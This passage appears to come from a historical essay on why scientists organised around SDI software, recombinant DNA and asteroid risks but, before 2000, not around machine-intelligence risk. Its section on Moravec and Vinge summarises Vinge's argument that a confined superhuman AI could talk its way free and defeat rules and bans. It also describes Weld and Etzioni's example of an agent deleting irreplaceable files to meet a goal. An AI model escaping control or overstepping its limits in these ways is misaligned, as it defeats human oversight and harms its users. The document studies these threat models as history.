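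1. Engineers can usually describe a physical product with continuous mathematics, in which a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. Once they have checked that each part stays within its normal range, the product should hold no surprises.
2. A program is different. It has a huge number of separate states and little repetition among them, so continuous mathematics does not apply and nobody can test every case.
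3. Programmers therefore make software reliable by trial and error. They release it, watch it fail, and repair it. Parnas had heard of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.
4. SDI's programmers would have no such chance. They could not stage a realistic attack, they would not know what decoys the Soviet Union had until the day it used them, and the battle would be over before anyone could fix a fault.

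Parnas concluded that even if the program happened to be correct, nobody would have good reason to believe it. In other essays, he argued that neither mathematical proof nor AI would help. The proofs he had seen covered programs of under 500 lines, and a proof would also need a trustworthy description of what SDI's software had to do, which no one could write. He thought AI resembled intelligence about as closely as artificial flowers resemble flowers, and he distrusted programs built from experts' rules of thumb even more than ordinary ones, because their developers kept adding rules whenever the old ones failed.

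The fourth step repeats Wiener's 1960 point about speed. Parnas did not need Wiener's other point, about giving a machine the wrong purpose. He and CPSR, which sold copies of his papers, were trying to persuade the public that computers could do less than their promoters claimed. The concern about machine intelligence depends on machines being able to do much more, which is probably one reason an organisation with several AI researchers among its leaders did not take it up.

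### The experts who disagreed

John McCarthy, who in 1972 had thought it too early to act on the dangers of AI, believed the critics of SDI were abusing their authority. In a letter drafted on 31 July 1985, he complained that they were "speaking beyond their competence" to help a political cause (McCarthy, 1985). His main example was the program that ran AT&T's electronic telephone switching. It had 50 million lines of code, against an estimated 6 to 10 million for SDI, and in his account it had worked from the moment AT&T turned it on. He also believed programmers could prove parts of a program correct and simulate battles harder than any real battle. A second draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), adds that no principle of computer science rules out ten million correct lines. That is true, but Parnas's objection was that nobody would be able to tell whether they were correct.

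The panel that Parnas had left gave a better answer that December in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). Its members included professors from Princeton, Berkeley and the California Institute of Technology. They judged that the software was within reach of technology "that could be developed within the next several years". But they conceded that "short of a war, there can never be a full-scale test", and criticised the contractors for designing the weapons first and treating the software as an accessory.

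They proposed letting groups of satellites fight largely on their own. They estimated that close coordination would improve the system's performance by only about 20 percent, and they considered it the main obstacle to testing. When parts do not depend on one another, planners can combine the results of separate tests. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 trials, they can expect a similar proportion in war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. This reasoning applies to SDI only if the satellites also fail independently. A hundred satellites running the same program could all fail because of the same software error or the same decoy.

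Congress asked its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, to examine the question. The advisory panel for the office's report, *SDI* (1988), included both Parnas and Charles Seitz of the Eastport group. The office concluded that there was a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure, which it defined as a loss of at least 90 percent of performance, the first time the system was used in a real war. It also noted that the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification, which weakens McCarthy's example. SDI officials replied that they could manage the software problems and that the military had deployed other systems without complete tests. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, listed the office's finding among the critics' "incorrect assertions" in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle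 Management*.

Nobody built the shield Reagan described, so the dispute was never tested directly. The nearest evidence comes from Patriot, a much simpler missile defence that the United States used in the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot had intercepted six targets on the test range. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, it then missed at least 28 of 29 Iraqi missiles, largely because they broke up and corkscrewed as they fell. Its designers had also expected crews to run it for only a few hours at a time. When crews left it on for days, a timing error built up, and Patriot missed a missile that killed 28 Americans at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia; the correction arrived the next day. This supports Parnas's claim that war exposes faults that tests do not, though it cannot show whether the Eastport design would have avoided them.

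### How CPSR scores

Officials came to recognise CPSR's expertise, but slowly. Webber (2014) argues in *The problem of missile defence* that the Reagan administration began to take notice of the arguments about software only when a senior engineer resigned from the programme. By the late 1980s a congressional office was taking the same arguments seriously. The FBI also dropped a plan to track people's movements through its national crime database after CPSR criticised the plan in 1988. Eric Roberts, then CPSR's president, wrote that CPSR's report was publicly credited with the decision.

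Members believed that professionals must answer for what others do with their skills, even to their own detriment. Some lost research opportunities by refusing military money, and a major computing conference denied the group a booth. Outside CPSR, science and engineering faculty signed a pledge, quoted by the American Physical Society (APS), not to seek or accept SDI funds. But the agreement was narrow, since many founders opposed nuclear weapons as such and Parnas, their most valuable ally, did not.

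Their causal belief was complete in Haas's sense. They explained why large programs fail, why these ones would fail in war, and how a policy of keeping computers out of irreversible decisions would prevent the harm. They also had a common policy enterprise: they analysed military plans, published a newsletter, toured the country with a slide show, and later lobbied from an office in Washington.

The case that CPSR meets Haas's criteria is weakest on shared standards of validity. CPSR and its allies agreed that nobody should trust a program until people had used it under realistic conditions, but McCarthy and others with equal standing rejected this test. In *Speaking as scientists*, Rebecca Slayton, who studies science and technology policy, compares the computing experts with the physicists who argued over SDI's lasers and rockets. She finds that the physicists reached a measure of consensus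 by appealing to natural laws, while the computing experts remained divided between theory and practice. Her *Disciplining Technopolitics* adds that the computing experts persuaded people by appealing to common sense. Haas requires agreement on tests only among a community's own members, so CPSR qualifies, but it could not claim to speak for its discipline as the ozone chemists did.

The experts on both sides at least had a place to argue, an electronic newsletter about computer failures edited by Peter Neumann. In August 1985 Neumann published contributions from Parnas and McCarthy in the issue that opens with *Introduction, and more recent risk items*.

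CPSR was therefore an epistemic community for most of the 1980s, but its cohesion did not outlast the Cold War. Membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89 and fell to 1,800 by 1995. In 1990 the founders of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group defending civil liberties online, rescued CPSR's finances with $275,000 for work on that subject. Terry Winograd, an AI researcher at Stanford and a former president of CPSR, objected that lawyers were doing most of this work and that his own professional knowledge had little bearing on it. Ornstein agreed. Both men came close to passing Haas's withdrawal test. CPSR carried on until 2013. The Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* announced its end. Parnas and Weizenbaum were early winners of that award.

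### Moravec and Vinge

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote for the general public. In *Mind Children* (1988), he extrapolated the falling price of computing and expected a ten-million-dollar supercomputer to match the human brain by 2010, and a personal computer to do so by 2030. He thought robots would then overtake people and eventually replace them. In *Robot* (1999), he compared the likely effect of superior robots on people in an entirely free market to the effect on South America's marsupials when mammals arrived from the north.

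Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children and thought it natural for them to inherit the world, so he was not warning anyone. He did, however, want laws to keep robot-run companies cooperative for as long as possible. He had professional standing and much of the causal belief about machine-intelligence risk, but he did not share the value that would have made that inheritance a problem. His case illustrates why Haas lists normative beliefs separately from causal ones.

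Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He used the word "Singularity" for the point beyond which people could no longer foresee events. He presented this full argument at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He had already published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

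Vinge built on Good's intelligence explosion and complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing conclusion. A machine that much more intelligent than people would be no more their tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He then considered three ways to stay in control and rejected them all:

- Confinement would fail because of the difference in speed. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers would have years of its own time in which to devise helpful-sounding advice that happened to set it free.
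- Built-in rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would make a machine less capable. Competitors would then prefer to build machines without them.
- Legal bans would fail for the same reason. Automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country that forbade it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

Vinge's discussion of control was the fullest since Wiener's, and it went beyond Wiener by explaining why the obvious remedies might not work. But it gave experts nothing to ask of a government. Vinge preferred research that would use computers to enhance human intelligence, hoping that people would become the superhuman minds themselves. His evidence was mainly the steady improvement of hardware, which gave little indication of when anyone would learn to write the software.

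The talk's audience was interested in the future of spaceflight. NASA printed the paper in the symposium's proceedings, and the *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine with roots in the counterculture, published a slightly different version. Moravec kept a copy of Vinge's paper on his university web pages, so he and Vinge knew of each other's ideas. The term "Singularity" caught on among futurists, but no agency or scientific society began a study of the danger.

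### A call to arms

Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, took the opposite approach in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, a paper for the main American AI conference. They discussed programs of the kind their colleagues were already building. In one example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 percent, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. Wiener's bottle factory had gone wrong in the same way, but Weld and Etzioni's agent was close to something a laboratory could run.

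In "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", published in 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to define harm precisely enough for a program to avoid it. They answered part of the question with two new kinds of instruction. The first, "dont-disturb", names conditions that the agent must never violate while it carries out a task. The second, "restore", lets the agent change something temporarily but tells it to put the thing back afterwards. They showed how a planning program could respect both while searching for a sequence of actions. To simplify the problem, they assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about its surroundings and that its actions always had predictable results.

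These assumptions exclude most of what worried Vinge, and somebody still had to list everything the agent should leave alone. Weld and Etzioni also had a practical motive, since they expected society to reject autonomous agents unless their makers had "some credible means of making them safe". They called on fellow researchers to solve a technical problem so that the technology could succeed, and they proposed no law or public body. Others doubted that rules could make agents safe. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for the magazine *IEEE Computer*, Clarke (1993) used Asimov's own stories to argue that no set of rules could reliably constrain robots.

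Recognised experts made the call in a suitable venue, with a method that others could check. Some researchers later worked on related planning problems, but no society, regular meeting or joint statement followed. The reason is unclear, though it may be that few people in 1994 had an agent capable of deleting anything important.

### The transhumanists

Transhumanists met regularly in the 1990s to talk about superhuman machines, but few of them had professional standing in AI. They hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, limited intelligence and other human constraints. The philosopher Max More and the law student Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and an institute, an e-mail list and a series of conferences followed. Moravec spoke at the first conference, in 1994. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly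 to make the movement more academically respectable.

The members discussed Good, Moravec and Vinge at length, and many came to regard superhuman machines as likely within their lifetimes. Most looked forward to them. The extropians, as More's group called themselves, leaned strongly libertarian and were more inclined to see government as an obstacle to progress than as a source of protection. They had the contact and mutual encouragement that the academic writers lacked, but neither outside recognition nor a wish to influence policy. Some people who met through these lists later worked on the danger full time, beginning with the founders of the Singularity Institute in 2000.

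The ratings for CPSR below apply to weapons software in the 1980s, and the others to machine-intelligence risk up to 2000.

| | CPSR | Machine-intelligence risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised expertise | Shared by a network | Shared by a network of AI researchers, few of whom discussed the danger |
| Normative beliefs | Shared by a network | Held by individuals, who disagreed about whether the outcome was bad |
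| Causal beliefs | Shared by a network | Held by individuals, and discussed by a network without recognised expertise |
| Validity standards | Shared by the network, disputed by other experts | Absent |
| Policy enterprise | Shared by a network | Absent until 2000, then held by one individual |

### Bill Joy's proposal

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* for the April 2000 issue of *Wired* (Joy, 2000). He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference. Kurzweil expected people to merge with intelligent machines. Joy also read Moravec's *Robot*, and he was alarmed that men he respected thought such things were near.

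Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms. He feared all three because their products, unlike a bomb, might copy themselves and multiply beyond anyone's control. Small groups might also one day need only knowledge and a computer to use these technologies, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large factories. This reasoning fits an engineered germ better than an intelligent machine. On robots, Joy relied mostly on Moravec's argument that a superior species displaces an inferior one.

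Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He took the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, wanted inspections to verify that laboratories complied, and asked scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. He had evidently studied the atomic scientists and understood that he needed an institution. He had also suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject as an extension of its work with Pugwash, and regretted that the Pugwash meetings had started about fifteen years too late.

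The essay attracted much attention. Markoff (2000) reported on it the day the magazine went on sale, and described Joy as departing from his industry's usual optimism. On 1 April Joy debated Kurzweil and Moravec at a Stanford meeting organised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

Most published replies rejected relinquishment. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted that the dangers were real but thought the technologies inevitable, since they would come from thousands of small, useful advances that only a totalitarian world government could stop. He favoured ethical guidelines, oversight and narrow prohibitions, such as a ban on machines that can replicate in the natural environment. He cited programmers' success in containing computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. The comparison is weak, because people can usually recover from a computer virus and learn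 from it. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid objected that Joy had extrapolated the technology without allowing for how society would respond to each development as it came.

Both replies exposed how little Joy had said about which research to stop, who would decide, and how inspectors would recognise the prohibited research, though neither ruled out the danger. The atomic scientists had worked out answers to similar questions together over months of meetings, whereas Joy wrote alone and founded no organisation afterwards. In 2005 he and Kurzweil criticised the US government for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, a much narrower objection that had nothing to do with intelligent machines.

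## Which conditions were missing before 2000

Turing, Wiener, Good, Michie, Vinge and Joy all raised the possibility that people could lose control of machines, but none of them left a lasting organisation devoted to the problem. In the same half-century, physicists organised against the nuclear arms race and computer scientists against missile defence. Biologists organised over the risks of their own gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, and astronomers over the risk from asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s. The biologists and astronomers are the closest comparison to the AI researchers, because they too feared a disaster that had not happened.

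### Five candidate conditions

Haas's framework suggests five things that experts may need before they can form a community.

- Authority over the hazard: society already regards some profession as the people to ask about this danger, and not just about the technology behind it.
- A causal chain that others can check: outsiders to the founding group can test at least some of the steps from cause to harm, and from remedy to less harm.
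- A shock or demonstration: an accident, an attack or a striking result makes the danger hard to dismiss.
- Official demand: officials have a decision to make, such as whether to pass a bill, and know that they need advice.
- Ability to bear the cost: enough experts can afford to speak against their own field or the people who fund it. Haas expects shared beliefs to outweigh career pressures once a community exists, but somebody has to speak up before then.

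### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1980

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with restriction enzymes, join the pieces in new combinations, and put the result into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, worked with SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells cancerous in a laboratory dish. In 1971, other biologists heard that SV40 genes might end up in the bacterium *E. coli* in Berg's laboratory. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory warned that the staff could be at risk, and Berg paused the work because he could not be certain they were safe. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) says that Berg had suggested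 the experiment to a graduate student, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that he had not planned to put the virus into bacteria.

Many early gene-splicers had trained as biochemists and did not know how to protect themselves from infection. Microbiologists, who did know, raised the alarm.

By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had made *E. coli* copy frog DNA and carry a new antibiotic-resistance gene. Boyer spoke about the technique at a conference that June, and someone in the audience remarked, "Well, now we can put together any DNAs we want to." The organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the dangers, but many people had gone home by then. Those who remained agreed to write to the National Academy of Sciences. When Singer and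 Söll consulted all the participants by post, only a slim majority wanted to publish the letter.

The Academy asked Berg for advice, and he gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. David Baltimore and Richard Roblin were ready to call for a broad moratorium, while others thought this would infringe scientists' freedom to choose their experiments. They settled on a narrower request, published that July as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The eleven signatories, who included Cohen, asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to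 wait. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, to write guidelines.

Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine, although some Europeans distrusted it. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) quote the Zurich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a complaint that the Americans were setting up "a closed shop" in a field they would go on exploring themselves. The British public was more supportive, partly because smallpox virus from a London laboratory had infected a visiting technician in March 1973, and two people had died in the outbreak. The moratorium therefore followed a relevant laboratory accident, although there had not yet been one with recombinant DNA.

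In February 1975, 133 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with 16 journalists and four lawyers. Some of the biologists would not call any experiment hazardous because they feared making the moratorium permanent. Others expected governments to ban the research if scientists seemed complacent. Berg recalled that the debate changed when someone proposed sorting experiments by estimated risk and matching the precautions to it. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, also suggested breeding bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

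*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out precautions for each level of risk. Work at minimal risk called for laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking. High-risk work called for air locks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air. Biologists were to put off some experiments, including those with genes for toxins. The organisers conceded that their estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and that researchers who spliced genes did not usually study how bacteria survive in the wild. They wanted other specialists to study this, and expected to revise the categories as results came in. They had few facts about the hazard, but they had agreed on what evidence would change their minds, which is much of what Haas means by shared validity standards.

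An NIH committee then drafted guidelines so much looser that 48 biologists signed a protest. The committee tightened them in December, and the NIH issued them in June 1976. For some experiments, biologists had to use a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH had no power to regulate, but it could refuse to fund anyone who ignored the rules. Congress considered several bills but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them. According to Peterson, research resumed without any escapes, workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears would not come true, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines.

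By 1976 the biologists met all of Haas's criteria, but they also had interests to protect. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological warfare off the agenda, along with the question of whether the research should happen at all. They relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated, which is what members of an epistemic community should do, but relaxed rules also suited them. The moratorium is better evidence of their sincerity, because the scientists who called for it included some who had invented the technique and had the most to gain from continuing.

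### Asteroid impact, 1941 to 2010

The history of the asteroid hazard begins much like that of machine-intelligence risk. In 1941 the astronomer Fletcher Watson estimated how often asteroids hit the Earth, using the first three that astronomers had seen come close. In 1949 Ralph Baldwin warned in a book about the Moon that such impacts could happen again. He wrote that an explosion like the one that made the lunar crater Tycho would be "a horrifying thing" anywhere on Earth. Few other scientists gave the subject much thought, as NASA later acknowledged.

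That changed in 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by filling the sky with dust. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) explains that this challenged a long-held belief that nature changes only gradually, and that the discovery of a huge crater in Mexico later supported their proposal. NASA held a workshop on the hazard in 1981, and a summary of its conclusions appeared in a book eight years later.

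In 1989 an asteroid passed close to the Earth. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, responded by recommending studies of how to find such objects faster and how to stop one, and took its proposals to the science committee of the House of Representatives. In 1990 the House told NASA to organise two workshops. It reasoned that a collision was extremely unlikely but would have extremely large consequences.

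Twenty-four people from four continents joined the workshop on detection. Most were astronomers, but John Pike came from the Federation of American Scientists, which the atomic scientists had founded. Their report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992), is based on a simple argument.

1. The greatest danger comes from objects more than a kilometre across. One hits the Earth from once to several times in a million years, and the effects are global.
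2. Most of these objects pass near the Earth every few years, so telescopes can find them and astronomers can calculate their paths for centuries ahead.
3. If one were on course to hit the Earth, people would probably have several decades in which to deflect it. A comet on a long orbit might give only two years' warning.

The members asked for six new telescopes, at a cost of about $50 million plus $10 million to $15 million a year. NASA estimated that the network would cut the time needed for a nearly complete census from several centuries to about 25 years. The second workshop, on interception, met at Los Alamos in January 1992. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception Workshop* covers methods of deflecting or destroying an object.

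Nobody built the network as planned. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told the House that ten years earlier there had been "very little recognition or support outside this committee". In July 1994 a comet struck Jupiter. Landis, Johnson and Fast, in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, credit the collision with much of the impetus for the search programme NASA started in 1998, when Congress told it to find 90 percent of the kilometre-sized objects within ten years. NASA used older telescopes and was close to the goal by 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). NASA reached it at the end of 2010.

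The astronomers had met, agreed on a method and put a plan to Congress before a comet hit Jupiter. The collision helped them get a programme, which fits Cross's view that shocks help a community gain influence more than they help it form.

### What varies with the outcome

The table compares these cases with the ones in earlier sections. It treats asteroid impact before and after 1980 as separate cases, which adds a second case in which qualified people gave a warning but no network formed.

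| Case | Authority over the hazard | Checkable causal chain | Shock or demonstration | Official demand | Ability to bear the cost | Network formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1945–46 | Yes | For the physics, less for the politics | Hiroshima | Yes, a bill in Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Missile defence critics, 1980s | Yes, but other experts disputed it | Mostly | No failure in war, but familiar software faults | Yes, a programme to fund | Yes, at some loss | Yes |
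| Recombinant DNA, 1971–76 | Yes, with microbiologists' help | Yes, step by step | A working technique, no accident | Yes, after scientists asked | Yes | Yes |
| Asteroid impact, 1941–79 | Yes | Only roughly, with no remedy | No | No | Little cost | No |
| Asteroid impact, 1980–98 | Yes | Yes | Extinction hypothesis, near miss, Jupiter | Yes, after experts asked | Little cost | Yes |
| Machine-intelligence risk, to 2000 | Over computers, not over loss of control | No | No | No | Some could | No |

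Having obvious authorities on a subject does not explain whether or when an expert community formed around its risks. Astronomers were as obviously the people to ask about asteroids in 1949 as in 1980, and nobody knew more about thinking machines than AI researchers did. But genetic engineers had an advantage over AI researchers because they could turn to microbiologists, who had long experience of containing infections. No older profession had experience of machines that resist correction.

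The ability to bear the consequences of speaking out explains even less. Astronomers who asked for a survey were asking for more telescopes, which took no courage. Wiener gave up military work and spoke freely, but still won no following. Fear of losing funding may explain why some AI researchers stayed silent, since they depended on a few funders. The biologists protected individuals by asking everyone to stop at the same time, so that nobody who complied would fall behind a competitor.

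An expert community can clearly form without an accident. No genetically engineered organism had hurt anyone by 1976, and no missile defense system had failed in a war when CPSR began its campaign. But every network that formed had something real to examine, whether a ruined city, a faulty program, a bacterium carrying frog DNA or a crater, while Wiener had only a harmless checkers program.

Official demand existed in every case where a network formed and in no others. But in two of those cases the experts created the demand themselves, which makes its role harder to judge. The NIH wrote guidelines at the request of Berg's group, and the House acted on asteroids after a professional society approached it. Demand may therefore be an early result of a community as much as a condition for one. Governments did ask for advice on computers in the 1960s and 1970s, so AI researchers could probably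 have found officials willing to listen, but the Serbelloni group had nothing to ask them for.

Of the possible missing conditions, a causal chain that experts could check fits the pattern best. Biologists could test whether a strain survived in the gut, whether it passed its new genes to other bacteria, and whether those genes did any harm. Astronomers could count asteroids and calculate their orbits. Each group also had a remedy that someone could start work on. The arguments of Good, Wiener and Vinge contained steps that others could debate, but the decisive steps concerned machines that did not exist, and Vinge rejected the obvious remedies. Weld and Etzioni came closest to a testable remedy in 1994, but it was for programs far too simple to escape human control.

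### What so few cases can prove

Five conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only six rows, so many explanations will fit it. The conditions also tend to occur together, because experts gain authority when others can check their evidence, and officials are more likely to consult experts who have authority. Four of the six rows are successes, which leave better records than failures. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows each outcome, and may mark a condition "partly" met because that fits the outcome.

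These are good reasons not to name a single cause. But even a small comparison can show that a condition isn't necessary, because one clear exception is enough. The recombinant DNA case is an exception to the idea that experts organise only after a disaster in their own field. The smallpox deaths in London came after Pollack had objected and after Berg had organised a first conference on laboratory hazards in January 1973, so they could not have prompted either action.

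The order of events helps to separate a checkable causal chain from official demand, which the table alone cannot do. For both asteroids and recombinant DNA, the evidence came before the official demand. The new evidence on asteroids came in 1980, and the request from the House in 1990. Biologists working on recombinant DNA were checking one another's plans for three years before the NIH had the task of writing guidelines. Comparing asteroid research before and after 1980 is also useful because the hazard and the profession stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect, however, because spaceflight had begun in the meantime and made deflecting an asteroid possible, so the remedy had changed along with the evidence.

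### Whether it was simply too early

The other objection is that there may be nothing to explain. No machine before 2000 came anywhere near escaping human control, so experts who ignored the subject may have been behaving sensibly. The early warnings look impressive now because machines have since become so capable. Readers in 1960 could not foresee that progress, and could not tell whether Wiener's warning about control was any sounder than his forecast of mass unemployment, which did not come true.

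The biologists' conduct is a partial answer. They stopped their own experiments over a risk nobody had demonstrated, based on estimates they admitted were intuitive. The feared organisms never appeared, yet Peterson finds broad agreement that the scientists who proposed the pause were unusually forward-looking. A lack of proven harm was therefore not a good enough reason for experts to do nothing.

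But this answer is limited, because the gene-splicing experiments were already possible. In 1974 several laboratories were planning them, and the scientists who signed the moratorium letter could say exactly which ones to defer. Anyone writing a similar letter about AI would have had no specific experiments to list. Much like AI researchers, biologists had been slow to act while the technology was out of reach. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how widely the press and the public were discussing "genetic engineering" by the early 1970s, but researchers did not agree to hold back until some of them could splice genes. On this evidence, McCarthy was right that 1972 was too early to regulate machine intelligence.

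The asteroid case shows that a remote and improbable danger can still attract a community, provided that experts have something to observe. No known object was on course for the Earth, and astronomers estimated the chance of a large impact in any one century at between about one and several in ten thousand. They still thought it reasonable to spend $50 million to find out more.

Being too early is a much weaker excuse for abandoning research on a risk than for avoiding regulation, especially when about half of those who answered Michie's poll did not think the risk negligible. At a similarly early stage, the biologists at Asilomar listed what they didn't know, worked out who could investigate it, and agreed to meet again. Michie's colleagues could have supported the study and the second conference he wanted without believing that a dangerous machine was near.

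## 2000 to 2008: shared beliefs and a research-only strategy

A few months after Bill Joy urged scientists to give up dangerous research, a small group of transhumanists founded an organisation to build a machine more intelligent than people. Its main researcher soon concluded that making such a machine safe was harder than building it. From 2005 a second organisation, at Oxford, studied the same danger alongside other threats to humanity's survival. The people around the two organisations formed the first lasting network concerned with machine-intelligence risk, and by 2008 they largely agreed on why the risk mattered and what would cause a disaster. Their leading writer on AI saw little use in campaigning for laws and argued for a research-only strategy that relied on technical work to prevent the disaster.

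### Two institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky was about 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with two fellow transhumanists, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Beard and Torres (2024) date the founding to 2005 in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk research, but Yudkowsky had already signed *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) as the institute's research fellow. That paper presents a theory of how a thinking machine could work, from its code up to deliberation, which fits the institute's original aim of building one.

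Yudkowsky took up safety early, asking in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) what design would make a machine benevolent as well as intelligent, and analysing how its psychology might differ from a person's. He still expected to write the program himself. In a 2008 blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled realising that he had avoided revising his beliefs for six years and now had to say, "I don't know how to do this yet." He added that this admission lowers a researcher's status, because both the public and other would-be builders want to see projects with programmers. By his own account, he stopped a project when he lost confidence in the beliefs behind it, which is close to the behaviour that Haas's withdrawal test is meant to detect.

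Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, established the Future of Humanity Institute within Oxford's philosophy department in 2005 with a donation from the computing author James Martin. The institute brought the study of machine-intelligence risk into a respected university, although this was only one of the dangers its few researchers studied.

The two groups were in close contact. In May 2001 Bostrom sent a draft of his main paper on existential risk to the extropians' e-mail list, where Yudkowsky also posted. Beard and Torres find echoes of Yudkowsky in the paper's passage on AI. Bostrom later included two chapters by Yudkowsky in a book he edited. Earlier writers who warned about machine intelligence had not built on one another's work so directly.

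### The value of the long future

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Earlier scientists had mostly written about one danger at a time, and about death and collapse. Bostrom grouped the dangers by what humanity would lose. By that standard, wars, plagues and famines could look like "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they had not changed humanity's long-term fate, but a future in which people survived indefinitely without ever developing into something greater would count as a catastrophe.

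A second paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), estimated how much there was to lose. As Beard and Torres summarise it, Bostrom supposed that the group of galaxies around our own contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars, each able to support about 10<sup>10</sup> people, which gives 10<sup>23</sup> lives per century. If our descendants turned planets into computers and ran simulated minds on them, the figure could reach 10<sup>38</sup>.

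Bostrom concluded that safety mattered far more than speed, although these numbers seemed to give a reason to hurry, since every century of delay loses all the lives that people could have started in it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses everything. If the usable future is a billion years long, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years. Transhumanists who accepted this argument had a reason to care about the safety of the machines they were looking forward to. Moravec had been content for robots to inherit the world, but on Bostrom's view it mattered a great deal what the robots would do with it.

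The calculation depends on total utilitarianism, a disputed theory that aims for the greatest total well-being and therefore counts creating happy people as good. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued instead that utilitarians should want people to be happy but need not care whether additional happy people come into existence. Someone who agrees with Narveson can still think it terrible for a machine to kill everyone alive, but would have much less reason to put a small chance of extinction ahead of poverty or disease. But Haas requires only that a community's members share its values, and most of this network did accept that humanity's long future had overriding importance.

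### What would cause the disaster

Yudkowsky set out the causal belief at length in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He began with Good's intelligence explosion and used the first nuclear reactor to explain how a slow project could have a sudden result. Fermi's team built the reactor in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite in a Chicago squash court. A chain reaction grows by itself if *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1.

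In Fermi's reactor, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, a number physicists call *k*. About 1,200 generations of neutrons passed every two minutes, and 1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,200 times is roughly 2, so the neutron intensity doubled in that time. If *k* had been 0.9994, one fission would have led to an average of about 1,700 in all before the chain stopped. Yudkowsky suggested that improvements to an AI might behave like neutrons. If each one made slightly more than one further improvement possible, the AI could start improving rapidly after years of slow work by its programmers.

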